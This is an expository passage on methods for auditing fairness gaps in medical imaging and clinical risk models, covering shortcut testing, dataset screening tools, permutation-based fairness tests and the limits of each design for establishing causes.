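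Researchers usually test whether a network encodes race by freezing it and training a new final layer to predict race. When Glocker and colleagues did this with several networks, their disease model identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. A model trained only on White patients reached 0.79, one trained only on everyday photographs reached 0.78, and even one with random weights reached 0.67. The network trained on photographs can't have learned a link between race and disease, so a positive result is almost no evidence that a model uses race to predict disease. A negative result would be more informative, because a model can't use information that its features don't contain.

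Glocker and colleagues then checked whether the direction in the features that separates ill from healthy patients also separates patients by race. They saw no clear sign of this, but the scores for fluid around the lungs were shifted for Black patients, and the gap for that condition had remained after resampling. They don't rule out that the models make weak use of race.

Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that encoding demographic information leads to fairness gaps. They found information about age, race and sex in models for X-rays, skin photographs and eye images, and models with less of this information had smaller gaps at other hospitals. This suggests a connection, but the team also trained those models differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of encoding.

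### Shortcut testing

A more direct test is to change how strongly a model encodes an attribute and see whether the gap changes. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this for age and race in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They say an attribute acts as a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving the model's performance. This definition allows for an attribute such as age, which can be a real sign of higher risk and still mislead a model that relies on it too much.

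Their method has four steps:

1. Give the network two final layers, one that predicts the disease and one that predicts the patient's age from the same features.
2. Train many versions. In some, the age layer's errors push the network to encode age more strongly, and in others the researchers reverse the push so that the network discards age.
3. Freeze each network and measure how accurately a new layer can predict age from its features.
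4. Check whether versions that encode age more strongly also have larger gaps between ages.

The team trained 125 versions of a model that detects fluid around the lungs, with five random starts at each of 25 strengths of push. For each version, they estimated how sensitivity and the false positive rate changed with age. They then averaged the absolute values of the two slopes, so the result is zero if neither rate changes with age. A value of 0.01 means the odds change by about 10.5% per decade of age, since e^(0.01 × 10) = 1.105.

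To check that the test worked, the researchers also altered the training data. In one version, they removed patients until those with the disease were 11.2 years older on average than those without it, so that a model could use age as a shortcut to predict the disease. In another, they matched the ages of the two groups. A negative correlation in the table means that models with larger errors in predicting age, and therefore weaker encoding of age, had smaller gaps.

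| Training data | Correlation between age-prediction error and gap | Evidence of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 (p = 0.016) | Weak |
| Larger age difference | −0.67 (p < 0.001) | Strong |
| Ages matched | 0.12 (p = 0.22) | None |

The experiment also confirms that age encoding alone is a poor guide to the size of the gap. Among versions that predicted age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the gap measure averaged 0.0016 with matched training data and 0.0384, 24 times as much, with the larger age difference.

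In detecting an enlarged heart on Stanford's X-rays, versions of the model that encoded race more strongly tended to have larger racial gaps (correlation 0.47). Some versions had smaller gaps than the original model and performed just as well. This is better evidence that a model uses race than any test on a frozen network, because the researchers themselves varied how strongly the model encoded race.

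In a third case, a skin model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but changing how strongly the model encoded age produced no significant trend in the gap (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). A shortcut had seemed likely because the model encoded age strongly and the patients with acne in its training data were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older people or labels of unequal quality.

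The results for acne and lung fluid differ less than the verdicts suggest. The correlations were −0.18 and −0.22, and only the second was significant. Significance also depends on how many versions of the model the team trained, and a couple of dozen more with the same correlation would have made the acne result significant too. Brown and colleagues say that their test detects a shortcut but doesn't measure its strength. They also caution that it can mislead if training doesn't vary the encoding widely, or if some groups are too small to estimate the gap reliably.

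This test requires the training data and the means to retrain the model, so an auditor who has only the finished model can't run it. The results describe the method used to build the model, and the finished model is one example of what that method produces.

Researchers also need to know which attributes to vary. G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, screens a dataset for likely shortcuts before anyone trains a model. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, G-AUDIT rated image height, image width and year of collection as the greatest risks in a set of medical images. Auditors who examine only age, race and sex might overlook image size. In a set of written health records, clinical specialty was a greater risk than sex or race for several tasks. The tool finds features that a model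 could exploit, but only a test on the model can show that it did.

### FairLogue and shuffled group labels

The FairLogue software toolkit compares the observed gaps with those that appear when patients are assigned to groups at random. In *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) applied it to two kinds of risk model, rebuilt from earlier publications with data from All of Us, a large American research programme. One kind predicts bleeding within 90 days in people who take common antidepressants, and the other predicts stroke within two years in people with atrial fibrillation.

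The stroke model's gaps were larger for combinations of race and gender than for gender alone, and on all three measures at least slightly larger than for race alone:

| Gap in | Race | Gender | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people flagged | 13.1 points | 1.5 points | 13.8 points |
| False positive rate | 10.1 points | 1.3 points | 10.3 points |
| Sensitivity | 1.8 points | 3.2 points | 9.4 points |

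Random group labels produced gaps about as large as those found with the real labels. Souligne and Subbian conclude that the real gaps probably come from related factors, such as other illnesses or income, and not from direct discrimination by the model.

The test doesn't support that conclusion. Random labels are unrelated to illness and income as well as to race and gender, so if one group's other illnesses had made the model miss more of its strokes, the real gap should have been larger than the random ones. Chance would produce a real gap no larger than the random ones, so the result gives no reason to prefer any cause, including illness and income.

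Chance could plausibly explain the gap in sensitivity. The test data contained 353 strokes. If these were spread evenly over the four combinations of race and gender, and the model had the same true sensitivity in all four, somewhere between 50% and 80%, the expected difference between the best and worst group would be 9 to 11 points. The observed gap was 9.4 points. A real difference of that size could also exist, but 353 strokes would be too few to detect it.

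The results for the bleeding models were less reassuring. Average unfairness in negative predictions ranged from 0.14 to 0.315 across the groups of antidepressant users, above the 0.10 that the researchers treated as the acceptable limit on FairLogue's scale. This finding is missing from the abstract's statement that most disparities matched those expected under random labels. The intervals for individual groups overlapped widely, and only 667 of the 12,850 people had a bleed, so the excess is uncertain too. Souligne and Subbian acknowledge that their method assumes the recorded variables capture how group membership relates to risk, and that missing variables could affect the diagnosis.

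### A diagnostic that fails without warning

KAISEN, the audit system that Roy and colleagues tested on synthetic patients, is designed to identify the cause of a gap automatically. It distinguishes between the model's reliance on a misleading proxy, such as a clinical measurement that runs artificially high in one group, and errors in the recorded diagnoses. Because the researchers generated the patients, they knew the true cause of each gap.

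The diagnostic takes two measurements. It first replaces the disadvantaged group's proxy values with typical values from a reference group and records how much the model's predictions change. It then compares how far the predictions are from the recorded diagnoses inside and outside the group. From each result, it subtracts the same measurement for a matched population with no built-in disparity. If both remainders are near zero, it reports no material disparity. Otherwise, it attributes the disparity to the cause whose measurement has the larger remainder.

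The researchers simulated 16 diseases three times each in three settings: a misleading proxy, wrong diagnoses and no disparity. The diagnostic identified all 144 cases correctly. They then changed the conditions:

| What the researchers built in | Blamed the model | Blamed the diagnoses | Reported no disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading proxy and wrong diagnoses together | 21 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
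| Misleading proxy, but the diagnostic examined the wrong columns | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 | 36 of 48 |

In the first row, every answer was half right, because the diagnostic can name only one cause. The diagnostic did worse in the second row, where the model was at fault in all 48 cases but was never identified as the cause. In 36 cases the diagnostic reported no problem, and this result looked the same as a correct all-clear. In the other 12, its result would have led the auditors to check the diagnoses.

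Roy and colleagues recommend that auditors choose the proxy columns in advance, justify them on medical grounds and report them with the result. Readers could then spot an obvious omission, but auditors can't list a proxy they haven't thought of. The perfect score also depended on the simulation's matched population without a disparity, which a hospital can't supply. The researchers say that the diagnostic should guide an investigation and not justify a remedy by itself.

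### Which designs can establish a cause

Designs that change something give better evidence of a cause than designs that only compare existing patients. Suppose Hospital A has a new scanner and an old one, and its auditors suspect that the scanners explain why the classifier misses more women. They start by stratifying, which means comparing women and men within each scanner:

| | New scanner | Old scanner | Both |
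|---|---|---|---|
| Ill women whom the model flags | 20 of 20 | 15 of 30 | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Ill men whom the model flags | 40 of 40 | 5 of 10 | 45 of 50 (90%) |

There is no gap within each scanner, so the difference in scanner use accounts for all 20 points in these data. But the hospital may send its sickest patients to the new scanner, and severe disease is easier to detect, so the scanner itself might make no difference. Each cell also has so few patients that chance could hide a gap within a scanner.

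Reweighting predicts how much the gap would shrink if women used the new scanner as often as men. In that case, 80% of women would be on it, and their expected sensitivity would be 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. Reweighting can also handle several variables at once, whereas a table split by all of them would have many empty cells. It still assumes that the model would detect disease as well in women moved to the new scanner as in those already on it, so the prediction is wrong if severity decides who gets which scanner. Glocker's resampling and the controlled evaluation of Pfohl and colleagues have the same limit, and can be wrong about the cause if an important variable is missing.

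Retraining gives stronger evidence because the researchers control what changes. They could retrain the classifier with more images from the old scanner, keep the total number of images and everything else the same, and repeat this from several random starts. If the new versions miss fewer women, the shortage of such images was part of the cause. Brown and colleagues varied the encoding of age in this way, and Obermeyer and colleagues varied the label by replacing medical costs with chronic conditions. The results are only as reliable as the diagnoses used to test the model. They also show how the model learns, not what would happen if the hospital changed its scanners, referrals or doctors' habits.

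To test whether a practice causes a gap, someone has to change the practice and measure the gap afterwards. Hospital A could randomly assign patients to its old and new scanners, run the unchanged classifier on everyone, and confirm the diagnoses with the same test in all patients. Severity would then differ between the scanners only by chance, so a smaller gap on the new scanner would be an effect of the scanner. If it is unethical to keep anyone on the old scanner, several hospitals could replace theirs in random order. Simply comparing the years before and after the replacement gives weaker evidence, because the patients and doctors may also have changed.

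A trial of this kind identifies a remedy that works at the hospitals that took part, even if nobody understands how the old scanner's images affect the model. It also needs many patients, because the gap measured on each scanner has its own chance error. Detecting a change in the gap between scanners requires about four times as many ill patients as detecting a gap of the same size. With 80% power, detecting a 20-point change requires roughly 470 ill patients, compared with 120 for a 20-point gap, and Hospital A's cohort has 100.
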